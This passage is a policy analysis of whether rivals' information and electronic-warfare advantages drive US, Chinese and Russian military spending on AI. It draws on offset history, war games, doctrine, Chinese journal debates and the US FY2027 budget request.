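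Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, shows how hard it is to make up for numbers with quality. It assumes that every unit can fire on every enemy unit, so a force's strength is the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of its size. An army outnumbered three to one therefore needs weapons nine times as effective to fight on equal terms. If the attackers arrive in two equal waves and the defenders can fight each in turn, the defenders' weapons need to be only 4.5 times as effective, or 2.25 times if the second wave never arrives.

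American planners therefore wanted to destroy the second wave, or "second echelon", while it was still far behind the front. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research from 1977 to 1981, later explained that the aim was to multiply the effectiveness of outnumbered troops, not only to build better weapons than the Soviet Union. CNA, an American research organisation, lists the technologies of this second offset as reconnaissance and battle-management systems, precision weapons, stealth aircraft and military uses of space such as GPS.

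Assault Breaker, a DARPA programme that began in 1978, joined several of these technologies into one kill chain. An aircraft's radar picked out vehicles far behind the front, and a ground station turned the radar tracks into a target for a missile. The missile flew there and released small bombs, each of which used a sensor to find a tank and steer towards it. In a test at White Sands, New Mexico, in 1982, five of these bombs hit five tanks. The tanks were parked, so the test was a poor guide to how the system would cope with a moving column, decoys or jamming. Jamming would have mattered most in the early steps, which relied on radar and data links. The bombs needed no link because they carried an early form of terminal guidance.

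Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, took this work very seriously. He argued that combining long-range sensors, computers and precise weapons in what Soviet writers called "reconnaissance-strike complexes" would make conventional arms nearly as effective as nuclear ones. He pressed for more investment in electronics, which the Soviet economy was poorly equipped to provide. Some Americans had hoped for this kind of pressure. Andrew Marshall, later one of the group behind the second offset, had argued at RAND in 1972 that the United States should try to "induce Soviet costs to rise". Ogarkov's response shows that the offset worried at least one of the people it was meant to deter. It is weaker evidence that the weapons would have worked, because a general who wants a larger budget has reason to describe the threat as severe.

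The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so the United States demonstrated its Cold War offset technologies in the 1991 Gulf War instead. The US-led coalition jammed and bombed Iraqi radars, F-117 stealth aircraft struck Baghdad, GPS guided troops across open desert, and two prototype radar aircraft developed from Assault Breaker tracked Iraqi vehicles. But fewer than one in ten of the bombs dropped were precision weapons, Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and the coalition had months to prepare. Gentile and colleagues caution that nobody can establish whether the Cold War offsets would have stopped a Soviet attack, although the planners of the third offset treated them as models. Chinese and Russian officers studied the war closely, while American forces came to depend on satellites and data links that a more capable opponent could attack.

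### Why the third offset turned to AI

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, argued that rivals had acquired the precision weapons and networks that once gave the United States its military advantage. China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences that made it much harder to send American forces to Asia or eastern Europe. In 2017, CNA described the third offset as an asymmetric response to this spread of technology, built on advances in AI and autonomy.

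Work based his case for AI on the idea that two sides with equally good sensors and missiles would compete on speed and on whose network survived. AI could speed up decisions, and autonomy could keep weapons useful after a network failed. In speeches in late 2015, he argued that cyber attacks, electronic attacks and very fast missiles would leave people too little time to respond, so forces would need learning machines. His five areas for investment also included networked weapons hardened against cyber and electronic attack. The other three were software that helps people decide, equipment that assists individual soldiers, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, all of which would be useful even if a force's links worked perfectly.

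Commercial technology was at least as important to the plan. The Pentagon had driven innovation during the earlier offsets, but by 2014 most innovation came from companies, especially in Silicon Valley, that had little interest in military customers. Work devoted much of his effort to changing how the Pentagon dealt with them. Gentile and colleagues also found contradictory views about which technology the offset should use. Work usually named AI, machine learning and autonomous vehicles, while others, and sometimes Work himself, were open to any technology that came with a plan for using it in battle. If officials had chosen a specific technology as a remedy for jamming, they would probably have been less flexible.

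Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted both that AI and autonomy clearly offset anything and that the United States would keep a lasting lead in them. The second doubt is more damaging because few states could build a stealth aircraft in the 1980s, whereas a rival can now hire programmers, buy chips and read published research. An advantage drawn from commercial AI may therefore need constant renewal, which would raise spending even if no adversary used jamming.

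The initiative was winding down by the time Work left in 2017, but the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, including the view of China and Russia as strategic competitors. Gentile and colleagues count this adoption and closer ties with Silicon Valley as successes, but they leave open whether the offset countered Chinese or Russian capabilities. Their account, which they present as a history and not as an audit, relies heavily on interviews with participants.

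Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, is perhaps the best-known AI programme to survive. It grew into the targeting system that US forces used against Iran. Work had justified AI partly by the danger of electronic attack, but Maven's first task was to search drone video for objects of interest, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Much of that footage came from the campaign against Islamic State, which had little ability to jam American drones.

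### The war game of October 2020

In October 2020 the Joint Staff tested a new Joint Warfighting Concept, its plan for how the armed services would fight together. The Pentagon classified the game and would not name it, but Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021) quotes an official as saying that one scenario was a battle for Taiwan. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the result in July 2021. According to Defense News (2021), the US side tried to do what it had done for 20 years, only better, and a "red team" playing the enemy predicted its moves.

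Hyten described two main weaknesses. The US side massed its ships and aircraft so that they could support one another, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. It had also assumed that information would be available everywhere, as it had been in the Gulf War, but it lost access to its networks almost immediately.

Hyten had already issued four directives in response. The first covered supplying forces under attack. The second, on "joint fires", was meant to let scattered units combine firepower without gathering. The third concerned Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to connect every service's sensors and weapons through shared networks. The fourth dealt with information advantage, which he described as the sum of the other three.

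In his directives, Hyten leaned towards dealing with network loss by building a stronger network rather than by making the force less dependent on one. He wanted troops to be "fully connected to a combat cloud" anywhere, at any time, which Defense One summarised as a demand for always-on, hackerproof networks. Joint fires, like a kill web, would make the force more dependent on its links. Hyten called the idea "unbelievably difficult to do".

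Press accounts of Hyten's remarks did not mention AI. The game relates to AI through JADC2, whose planners want fusion and decision software that would be useful even without jamming. The game therefore supports spending on resilient communications more directly than spending on AI.

JADC2 also began before the defeat in the October war game. In December 2019, an exercise in Florida linked F-22 and F-35 fighters, a destroyer, an Army radar, mobile artillery and commercial sensors to defend against simulated cruise missiles, and another test followed in July 2020. The defeat may have made the programme more urgent or changed its requirements, but it cannot have been the reason for starting it.

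### What a war game can prove

Some commentators thought the loss unimportant because US teams routinely lose war games. An article in War on the Rocks argued that it mattered because the concept was a top Pentagon priority and rested on a "fatally flawed" assumption of information dominance. Even if the game was unrealistic, a single run can expose the weakness of a plan that requires a working network and has no alternative if the network fails.

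A war game cannot show how likely the weakness is to matter, because its result depends on the rules people write for whether a jammer works, how quickly engineers restore a link and what a commander can do in the meantime. Defeats in the game are evidence only about the chance of losing under those rules. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, one defeat shows only that this chance is at least 5 per cent. Ten defeats in ten independent runs would show that it is at least about 74 per cent.

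Repeated public games give a better idea of which assumptions matter. CSIS ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times with varying assumptions and published the results in January 2023. It identified four conditions for defeating the invasion: Taiwanese resistance, immediate American involvement, access to bases in Japan, and enough long-range missiles to sink the Chinese fleet. Neither AI nor resilient communications was among them, but both could still be important, because a game that represents communications only roughly is unlikely to show their value.

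To test whether losing information creates a need for AI, war game organisers would have to run the same battle at least four times, with and without autonomous weapons, both when the network works and when it is jammed. Jamming would be a poor explanation for buying autonomous weapons if they helped equally in both conditions, but a much stronger one if they helped mainly when the network failed. The October 2020 game, as Hyten described it, combined lost networks, massed forces and a predictable plan, so his account does not show how much each contributed to the defeat.

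### The 2020 spectrum strategy

The Department of Defense (2020) made the clearest official link between AI and electronic warfare in its *Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy*, published in the same month as the game. The department warned that adversaries had spent 30 years studying American reliance on the spectrum and preparing to exploit it. AI appears under two of the strategy's five goals.

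| Objective | What AI would do | Problem it would address |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4: Manage the battle for the spectrum | Help commanders monitor signals and adjust operations as conditions change | Enemy interference, crowding and regulation |
| 1.5: Field disruptive capabilities | Improve jamming and deception, and combine sensor data to find targets | Rivals' larger forces and their own dependence on the spectrum |
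| 2.1: Use spectrum data in planning | Run autonomous systems that can use cloud services without constantly depending on them | Large amounts of data and a rapidly changing spectrum |

In Objective 1.5, the Pentagon proposed to attack an enemy's radars and links to "offset adversary capacity overmatch", that is, to use electronic warfare to make up for smaller numbers. AI was one of several technologies that would make the attack more effective.

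Objective 2.1 comes closest to requiring AI on the grounds that a connection may fail. A system that cannot always reach a distant data centre has to carry its own software, data and computing power, which makes the equipment heavier or the software less capable. A buyer would not accept these drawbacks out of general enthusiasm for AI.

Enemy jamming was only part of the strategy's reasoning. The Department of Defense complained that mobile broadband was crowding military users and that regulations were reducing the frequencies open to them. It also noted that technology for evading an enemy could improve access in peacetime. A radio that learns to find a free channel is useful near an American city as well as on a battlefield. Most of the strategy deals with training, data standards, alliances and managing the Pentagon's own offices.

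The strategy replaced earlier ones from 2013 and 2017. Within two months, *Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the Pentagon still needed to fix governance and oversight. It also found that China and Russia were improving their ability to threaten American use of the spectrum. Both findings matter for spending because officials can recognise a threat without giving anyone the authority to fund a response.

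### AI as a race in 2026

By January 2026, concern about losing information had almost disappeared from the Pentagon's AI strategy. A six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out a plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum uses the word "race" five times but never mentions jamming, electronic warfare or the electromagnetic spectrum.

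The memorandum attributes the race to rapid commercial progress. It orders officials to make the newest AI models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release and to remove obstacles to sharing data. It also asserts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It names no rival and describes the United States as already ahead in computing, models, investment and combat data. An offset strategy starts from a disadvantage, so the memorandum is better described as a plan to extend a lead.

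Some of the seven leading projects could still help forces that face jamming. "Swarm Forge" is to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. "Open Arsenal" is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Applying this to radar signals would address the slow updating of threat libraries that Vedula and colleagues documented. The memorandum also promises computing power "from datacenters to the edge", where edge means close to the troops. But the memorandum's stated reason is speed, and two of the projects deploy AI models and agents throughout the department, including in its offices, for purposes that have little to do with a contested spectrum.

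The memorandum's only direct reference to denying information is "C-C5ISRT", a term for disrupting an enemy's command, communications, sensing and targeting. The memorandum gives it as an example of the Pentagon's six critical technology areas, but it is not among the six that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, announced in November 2025. On his list, applied AI is meant to bring "decision superiority", according to the American Institute of Physics. ExecutiveGov's *DOD's Emil Michael Unveils 6 Critical Tech Areas to Advance Military Capabilities* describes a separate area that covers communications, navigation and spectrum control under degraded or denied conditions. The two areas could share technology, but officials presented AI mainly as a way to decide faster.

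The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) came out two weeks after the AI memorandum and mentions AI once, as a technology for rebuilding the defence industry. It lists electromagnetic warfare among the threats to the American homeland, and one sentence promises access to the spectrum needed to defend it. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* treats that list as an implicit reference to China. The strategy's "denial defense" in the western Pacific means convincing an attacker that an invasion would fail, and is unrelated to denying communications.

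DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) reported one use of "technology" in the new strategy, compared with more than 70 references to technology in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 in the 2018 one. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the administration was betting it could "out-produce China rather than out-think them". She argued that the omission matters because the strategy sets priorities that later drive investment. The AI memorandum is a reason to doubt that argument in the case of AI. It had just ordered every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three AI projects to speed up, so the broader strategy's scant mention of technology did not reflect a loss of interest in AI.

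These documents have also become less informative. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the public strategies issued since 2018 average 18 pages, compared with 86 for the reviews they replaced. The 2026 strategy states policy but doesn't explain how to carry it out, and it was published when the administration was already preparing its 2027 budget. Drafts had circulated since September, so budget officials may have known its contents, but the published text came too late to shape most of their work.

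### Reasons and justifications

There is some evidence that officials used these threats to justify programmes they already wanted. Hyten promoted JADC2 by citing a war game that took place after the programme began, and he did so at an event run by a defence industry association. Work and his colleagues chose the history they cited for its persuasive value. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told Gentile and colleagues that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work to inspire people. The reasons given also vary by office. The 2020 spectrum strategy presented AI as an answer to spectrum problems, while the 2026 AI memorandum presented AI as a race.

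Other evidence suggests that the arguments had some effect of their own. Work's ideas were unpopular in the Pentagon in 2014, so he was not simply justifying what the department already wanted. Hyten admitted that a concept developed by the Joint Staff itself had failed, an embarrassing way to win support if an easier one was available. Military writers had also discussed the link between AI and the spectrum before it became official strategy. Florenzen, Shulkitas and Bair (2019) opened their article with a force crippled by its dependence on radio and weighed the benefits and risks of using AI to direct spectrum operations.

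The change between 2020 and 2026 is harder to reconcile with jamming as the main driver of American AI spending. The war in Ukraine made the effects of jamming far more visible during those years, yet the Pentagon stopped citing jamming in its public case for AI and made commercial progress central to that case. The comparison is imperfect because different offices wrote the two documents and the 2026 memorandum has a classified annex, which may cover electronic warfare. But if jamming had been the strongest argument for AI in general, Secretary Hegseth, who issued the memorandum, would have had strong reason to use it.

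Technical requirements are better evidence of motive than speeches or strategies. A contract might require a drone to find its target after 30 minutes without a radio link or satellite navigation. That requirement adds expense and testing time and excludes some bidders, so an official who only wanted a pretext for buying AI would have little reason to include it.

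## Evidence from Chinese and Russian military writing

American officials wanted to offset the missiles and networks of China and Russia. Officers in both countries had already spent years writing about how to cope with American missiles and networks. If a rival's information advantage leads states to invest in AI, these officers should describe that advantage as a problem and AI as part of the answer. Chinese authors often do, while Russian officers long preferred jamming and turned to AI later.

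### From the Gulf War to informationized war

In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition took only weeks to defeat Iraq's large army, which had many Soviet and Chinese weapons. The defeat shocked the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In January 1993 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, issued a new "strategic guideline", the instruction that sets out which kind of war the PLA should expect and prepare for. He told the PLA to prepare for "local wars", meaning limited wars near China, under high-technology conditions. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy* traces this order to the lessons of the Gulf War.

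The next two guidelines changed only a few words. In June 2004 Jiang replaced "high-technology conditions" with "conditions of informationization". An informationized force links its sensors, headquarters and precision weapons through networks, so one unit can strike what another has seen. *China's National Defense in 2004* (China Daily, 2004), the white paper published that December, put informationization at the core of military reform and confirmed a cut of 200,000 troops, about 8 per cent of the force.

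By 2015 the government had dropped four Chinese characters from the guideline, changing "local wars under the conditions of informationization" to "informationized local wars". A researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science explained that information, once an important condition of war, now played the dominant role. *China's Military Strategy* (2015), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, said the PLA would win "system-vs-system operations" through information dominance, precision strikes and joint operations.

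Chinese leaders call the next stage of military modernization "intelligentization", the use of AI in sensing, command and weapons. Xi Jinping called for speeding it up in a 2017 party congress speech, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The white paper conceded that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed to improve its informationization and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It warned of "technology surprise" and a growing gap between generations of technology, and accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority.

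The 2019 white paper justified military AI by citing the existing American lead in information technology and the fear of falling further behind when a new technology arrived. The official strategy changed less than the language did. Slides from the US National Defense University list "informationized local wars" as the basis of the 2019 guideline as well, so intelligentized warfare was still a goal for later.

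### Systems confrontation

Chinese theorists also concluded from the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo that one side can win without destroying the other's troops. Much of the Yugoslav army survived the air war, but Yugoslavia still lost. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), written for the RAND Corporation, reconstructs the resulting theory from Chinese military textbooks, journals and newspapers.

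In this theory an army fights as an "operational system" with five parts: command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and support. The PLA calls a war between two such systems "systems confrontation." To win, a force attacks the links and nodes that hold the other system together until that system can no longer function. Engstrom found four kinds of target, roughly in order of importance.

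| Target | How to attack it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Jam or cut data links and strike key network sites | Units cannot use what others know |
| Essential functions | Disable command, reconnaissance or firepower | The rest of the system loses something it depends on |
| Physical structure | Destroy the nodes of each network with many precise strikes | The network breaks up |
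| Timing | Remove a sensor or weapon partway through an attack | The opponent has to start the process again |

Planners first have to find the bottlenecks. In the earlier example of a kill web with ten sensors, three command posts and ten launchers, destroying one sensor removes 30 of the 300 paths, while destroying one command post removes 100. Destroying all three command posts removes every path, even though all the sensors and launchers still work. If software let the launchers take targets directly from the sensors, 100 paths would remain even after every command post was destroyed. This is one reason a force that expects such an attack might want more autonomy.

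Attacks on timing work in a similar way. Suppose an opponent needs ten minutes to find a ship, assign a launcher and fire, but loses the launcher after eight. If it has to start again, it fires 18 minutes after first sighting the ship. By then, a ship moving at 30 knots will have travelled almost 17 km instead of nine.

The PLA would combine electronic warfare with missiles, artillery and cyberattacks. At the tactical level, according to *PLA Systems Warfare*, heavy rocket artillery would destroy radars while electronic warfare suppressed command networks. The US Army has included the theory in its training. In TRADOC's *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), the enemy attacks command systems first, then advanced weapons, then support systems, and finally morale. The document treats the information network as the force's "central nervous system".

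The theory can create demand for AI on both sides, because an attacker needs to work out quickly which nodes matter most and a defender needs to keep fighting after losing some of them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a newer Chinese concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps to find and strike the weak points in an opponent's system. This mainly serves the attacker. However, the theory predates the current interest in AI. Engstrom found it throughout Chinese military literature from the late 1990s onwards.

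### Why control of information comes before control of air and sea

In the twentieth century, armies and navies generally wanted control of the air before they tried to control land or sea. Engstrom reports that Chinese authors now put control of information ahead of all three. One of his sources gives the order as information first, then air and outer space, then land and sea.

The reasoning depends on the range of modern weapons. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect another ship of the same height beyond about 37 km, because of the curve of the earth. A missile that flies 300 km therefore needs an aircraft, satellite or drone to find its target and a data link to report the target's position. Without them, most of the missile's range is useless. Aircraft that fire at targets beyond the pilot's sight have a similar problem. A side that loses its sensors and links can use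 its ships and aircraft only at short range, even if all of them are intact.

In practice, control of information can depend on control of the air as well as lead to it. Surveillance aircraft cannot collect information if enemy fighters shoot them down, and bombing a radar is often the surest way to silence it. But even if the doctrine's sequence is too strict, the doctrine gives PLA planners a reason to fund sensors, networks and jammers early, since every other operation needs them.

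### The Strategic Support Force and its replacement

At the end of 2015, China reorganized its armed forces in line with a theory that treats electronic, cyber, space and psychological warfare as parts of the same fight. The new Strategic Support Force brought all four under one headquarters. Previously, separate departments of the old General Staff had run signals intelligence and electronic warfare.

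Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, a little over eight years after it was created, and replaced it with three forces. The Aerospace Force received its space units. The Cyberspace Force received its network-attack units and probably most of its electronic-warfare units. The Information Support Force became responsible for building and defending the PLA's networks, and Xi told it to keep information links open and to combine and protect data.

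China has not explained the change in detail. The old headquarters may have failed to integrate such different work, or Xi may have wanted more direct control over it. The PLA now has a force devoted to its own networks, separate from the units that attack an enemy's. This suggests that Chinese leaders worry about losing information as well as wanting to deny it to others.

The reorganizations are good evidence that the PLA takes the contest for information seriously, because moving commands and budgets is more disruptive than publishing an article. They are weaker evidence about AI. A shared network helps gather the data AI needs, but the PLA would want one even without AI.

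### What recent Chinese texts say about AI

In 2026, senior figures presented AI mainly as a tool for command and for uncrewed weapons. Xi told the Politburo in July that the PLA should use more "unmanned intelligent technologies", develop its network information systems and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). By naming networks and AI together, Xi treated AI as an extension of networks.

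Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, made more specific proposals in the journal *China Military Science*, which Сизов (2026) summarizes in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("Chinese military confirm the leading role of AI in future wars"). Zhu wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, display the situation in real time, use algorithms to draw up the best plans, and automate decisions with AI. His aim was to understand the battle and act on it faster than the opponent, a form of information dominance that has little to do with jamming.

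PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI enables operations") claimed more broadly in November that AI is changing how wars are won and can help at every stage of an operation. This claim applies equally well to jamming, logistics and staff work, and is general enough to be consistent with almost any purchase of AI.

Engineers have been more precise about AI in electronic warfare. Bresnick cites reports that the PLA is developing AI-enabled communications that better resist jamming. Some of the authors he read recommended "cognitive radio", which senses interference and changes its settings to avoid it. The simulations are by Xing and colleagues, at a PLA university, and by Cai and colleagues, some of whom work for a state-owned defence firm. They show that Chinese military institutions pay people to work on the problem, but not how much those institutions spend or what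 they have fielded.

The Chinese writers in Bresnick's study also disagreed about what to do when jamming cuts the link to a drone. Some wanted more autonomy, so the drone could operate without the link. Others wanted a better link, and 5G and networks that connect large numbers of devices and sensors were among the more popular suggestions. Several favoured networks that reorganize themselves when a node disappears. American commanders wanted something similar after the 2020 war game, when General Hyten asked for a hackerproof network. Fear of jamming evidently leads many officers in both countries to ask for stronger communications before they ask for weapons that can operate without them.

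### Chinese doubts about data and trust

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and staff of defence companies and research institutes wrote another 16. Most authors thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers somewhat exaggerated.

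Chinese military writers worried a great deal about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat experience to train AI systems on. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and simulations take time and money. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was kept on paper and seldom digitized. Even a war would not fully solve the problem, because an opponent's deception would make the data hard to label correctly, and an algorithm might learn to identify decoys as warships.

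The authors also doubted that commanders would or should trust the results. They wrote that AI systems are hard to explain, can behave unpredictably and may fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Some feared that a false alarm or a loss of control could start or widen a war. Others pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that China lacked common standards for testing.

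Several of these weaknesses would grow worse in a contest for information. An enemy can jam the link that carries a drone's video, corrupt the training data or design an input that the software misreads. According to TechNadu's *PLA’s Generative AI Expansion in Chinese Military Intelligence Raises Global Concerns*, PLA researchers also worry that foreign agencies could plant convincing fakes among the material that generative AI analyses for intelligence work. A rival's skill in electronic warfare and deception may therefore make the PLA want AI while making it less willing to rely on it.

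Many of the proposed remedies would raise spending. The authors suggested gathering more data, building better simulations, hiring commercial firms and developing methods that learn from few examples. Few proposals call for restraint, and Bresnick found that the authors generally still favoured developing the technology.

Some of the articles are old by AI standards, and Chinese models have improved enormously since 2022. But better models do not create combat data, and official authors still warn against expecting too much. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", October 2026) argues that technical superiority does not automatically become fighting ability. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organization, tactics and command.

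### Russian electronic warfare after 2008

Russia won its five-day war with Georgia in August 2008, but the war exposed serious weaknesses. Russia lost several aircraft, including a Tu-22M3 bomber, partly because its forces failed to suppress Georgian air defences. Radios worked so badly that one general reportedly borrowed a journalist's satellite phone. Two months later the defence ministry began the "New Look" reforms, which replaced many of the army's divisions with smaller brigades.

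Electronic warfare was one of the main beneficiaries. From 2009 the Russian army formed specialized brigades, eventually five, and gave ordinary combat brigades their own jamming companies. New equipment included Krasukha-4, which jams airborne radars, and Zhitel, which jams satellite navigation and satellite phones. Many of the ideas came from the Soviet army, which had planned to combine jamming with artillery strikes on NATO's headquarters and radios.

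Russia repaired its forces because of the Georgian war, but it chose their equipment with NATO in mind. Georgia had few airborne radars and precision weapons to jam, while NATO had built its way of fighting around them, as Russian officers had seen over Iraq, Yugoslavia and later Libya. The United States alone spent roughly ten times as much on defence as Russia in 2008, so Russia could not match NATO aircraft for aircraft. A truck-mounted jammer that disrupts a surveillance plane's radar or GPS over a battlefield costs far less than an air force equivalent to NATO's.

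In 2006, Vladimir Putin promised that Russia's answers to American military programmes would be asymmetric and less costly, although he was talking mainly about nuclear forces. Officers writing in Russian military journals later described electronic warfare as an asymmetric way to reduce an opponent's technological superiority. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine listed electronic warfare, precision weapons, command systems and uncrewed aircraft together among the features of modern conflict.

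Russia's use of jamming is a clear example of an offset, but jamming itself needs little AI. A jammer can drown out a GPS signal with enough power and a good antenna. The main exception was the control of the jammers. Russian press reports in the late 2010s described Bylina, a command system that would use AI to identify targets and assign jammers to them. Such a system could help a brigade with dozens of jammers avoid interfering with its own side. Russian units caused this kind of interference in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. The press reports do not establish that Bylina worked as intended.

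### Russian statements on AI and uncrewed forces since 2022

The war in Ukraine changed what Russian officials asked for. In August 2022 the defence ministry announced a department for developing AI. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2024 that Russia would create Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch, and one of its senior officers announced in November 2025 that the branch had been formed. Putin called for wide use of digital technology and AI in new weapons when discussing the arms programme for 2027 to 2036.

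Russia's new drone branch was largely a copy of the Unmanned Systems Forces that Ukraine created in 2024. Russian officials presented it mainly as a way to organize drone crews, train them and spread what worked at the front. A separate branch doesn't need AI, since crews can fly most drones by hand. The demand for AI came more from Ukrainian jamming, which gave Russia a reason to add terrain-matching navigation to its Geran drones.

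Russia built up jamming to offset NATO's information advantage, then met an opponent that jammed back, and bought some autonomy in response. Here electronic warfare did drive spending on AI, but the opponent's jamming mattered more than its superior networks.

### Offsetting and copying

Chinese authors at first borrowed heavily from the United States. In 1995, Wang Baocun and Li Fei of the Academy of Military Science defined information warfare partly in terms of American "command and control warfare", listing electronic warfare alongside deception, secrecy, psychological warfare and physical destruction. James Mulvenon, an American specialist on the PLA, told a conference in 1998 that many Chinese definitions sounded "eerily familiar" because they drew on American writing. The informationized force described in the 2004 guideline also resembled the networked force that had defeated Iraq.

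Systems confrontation is partly an offset, because it turns the dense connections that strengthen American forces into targets. The 2015 white paper endorsed this kind of asymmetry with the phrase "you fight your way and I fight my way". But the PLA also wants a dense network of its own, which will have the same vulnerability. A purely asymmetric strategy would have invested in attacking networks while avoiding dependence on them.

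Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, described intelligentization as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on a bend. He meant that a country behind in the existing technology may have a better chance when everyone has to learn a new one. This competition for the lead in AI gives China a reason to buy it even if American jamming never improves.

Other motives have little to do with American information advantages. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers who struggle to plan complicated operations would have the same trouble against any capable opponent. The textbooks Engstrom cites recommend greater numbers and a concentration of elite units for a force fighting with an inferior operational system.

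### How far the texts guide purchases

Specialists disagree about how much weight these writings deserve. Engstrom argues that systems thinking has had an enormous effect on how the PLA organizes, equips and trains. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he studied influence the PLA, since many do not work for it and those with access to secret programmes could not discuss them. Both can be right, because Engstrom relied heavily on doctrine and textbooks for future senior officers, while Bresnick studied a debate among specialists. PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 offer some support for Engstrom, as Probasco and colleagues found that they emphasized countering American advantages at sea and in space.

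Official texts can be too vague to settle the matter. When Bresnick wrote, the PLA had published no official guidance on how to fight an intelligentized war, and he considers the term deliberately vague. *Steady as She Goes* (Blasko 2019) criticizes the 2019 white paper for adding little detail about the most far-reaching military reforms since the 1950s. Important texts can also appear late. Jiang's speech introducing the 1993 guideline did not become public until 2006, after the PLA had adopted its next guideline.

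Translation is a further problem, because "information dominance" in the 2015 white paper is the official English translation of *xinxi zhudao*, which is closer to "information takes the leading role". Chinese theorists use a different term, *zhi xinxi quan*, for control of information at an opponent's expense. In the text printed by China Daily (2015), the English phrase also appears in the passage on weapons development, in a list of principles that includes "systems building" and "independent innovation". There it probably means that information technology should guide the design of weapons. A reader who knows only the translation could easily mistake this engineering principle for a plan to deny information to the United States.

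## Evidence from budgets and contracts

A government's budget is better evidence of its priorities than its published doctrine, because buying AI means forgoing something else. An officer who calls for more AI in a journal article doesn't have to make that trade-off. Budgets reveal less about motives, since a large item often pays for several things at once and may come with only a sentence or two of justification, written by people who want the money.

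The United States publishes far more detail about its military spending than China or Russia does, but much of what it published in 2026 was a budget request that Congress is unlikely to grant.

### The $102.5 billion request

The US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The Pentagon had requested $1.45 trillion for that year, 44 per cent more than Congress enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). About $1.1 trillion was discretionary, meaning Congress would provide it through the usual annual appropriations. The other $350 billion was requested as mandatory spending and needed a separate reconciliation law. Mandatory spending normally means payments the government is obliged to make, such as Social Security and interest on the national debt (Exchange Monitor, 2026), but Congress was not obliged to provide this $350 billion.

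The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $102.5 billion of the $350 billion to "next generation technology and autonomy".

| Line | $ billion | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Computing centres in the US and abroad, and containerised computers for use in the field |
| Drone purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, at sea and under water |
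| Counter-drone defences | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport to keep autonomous systems supplied |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and maintenance |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
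| Pace-setting projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The five drone budget lines total $53.6 billion, but only about 40 per cent of that would buy uncrewed systems or the software that coordinates them. More than a quarter would pay for defences against drones.

The largest line, for AI infrastructure, is about $46 billion, or 45 per cent of the $102.5 billion. The Department of War justifies it mainly on grounds of efficiency. Its offices have been buying graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in small separate clusters, which the department calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". It wants shared, government-owned computing centres instead. The Congressional Research Service lists a mandatory request of $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". This is probably part of the same $46 billion,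 because the service counts only procurement and research, not operating costs.

### DAWG and Replicator

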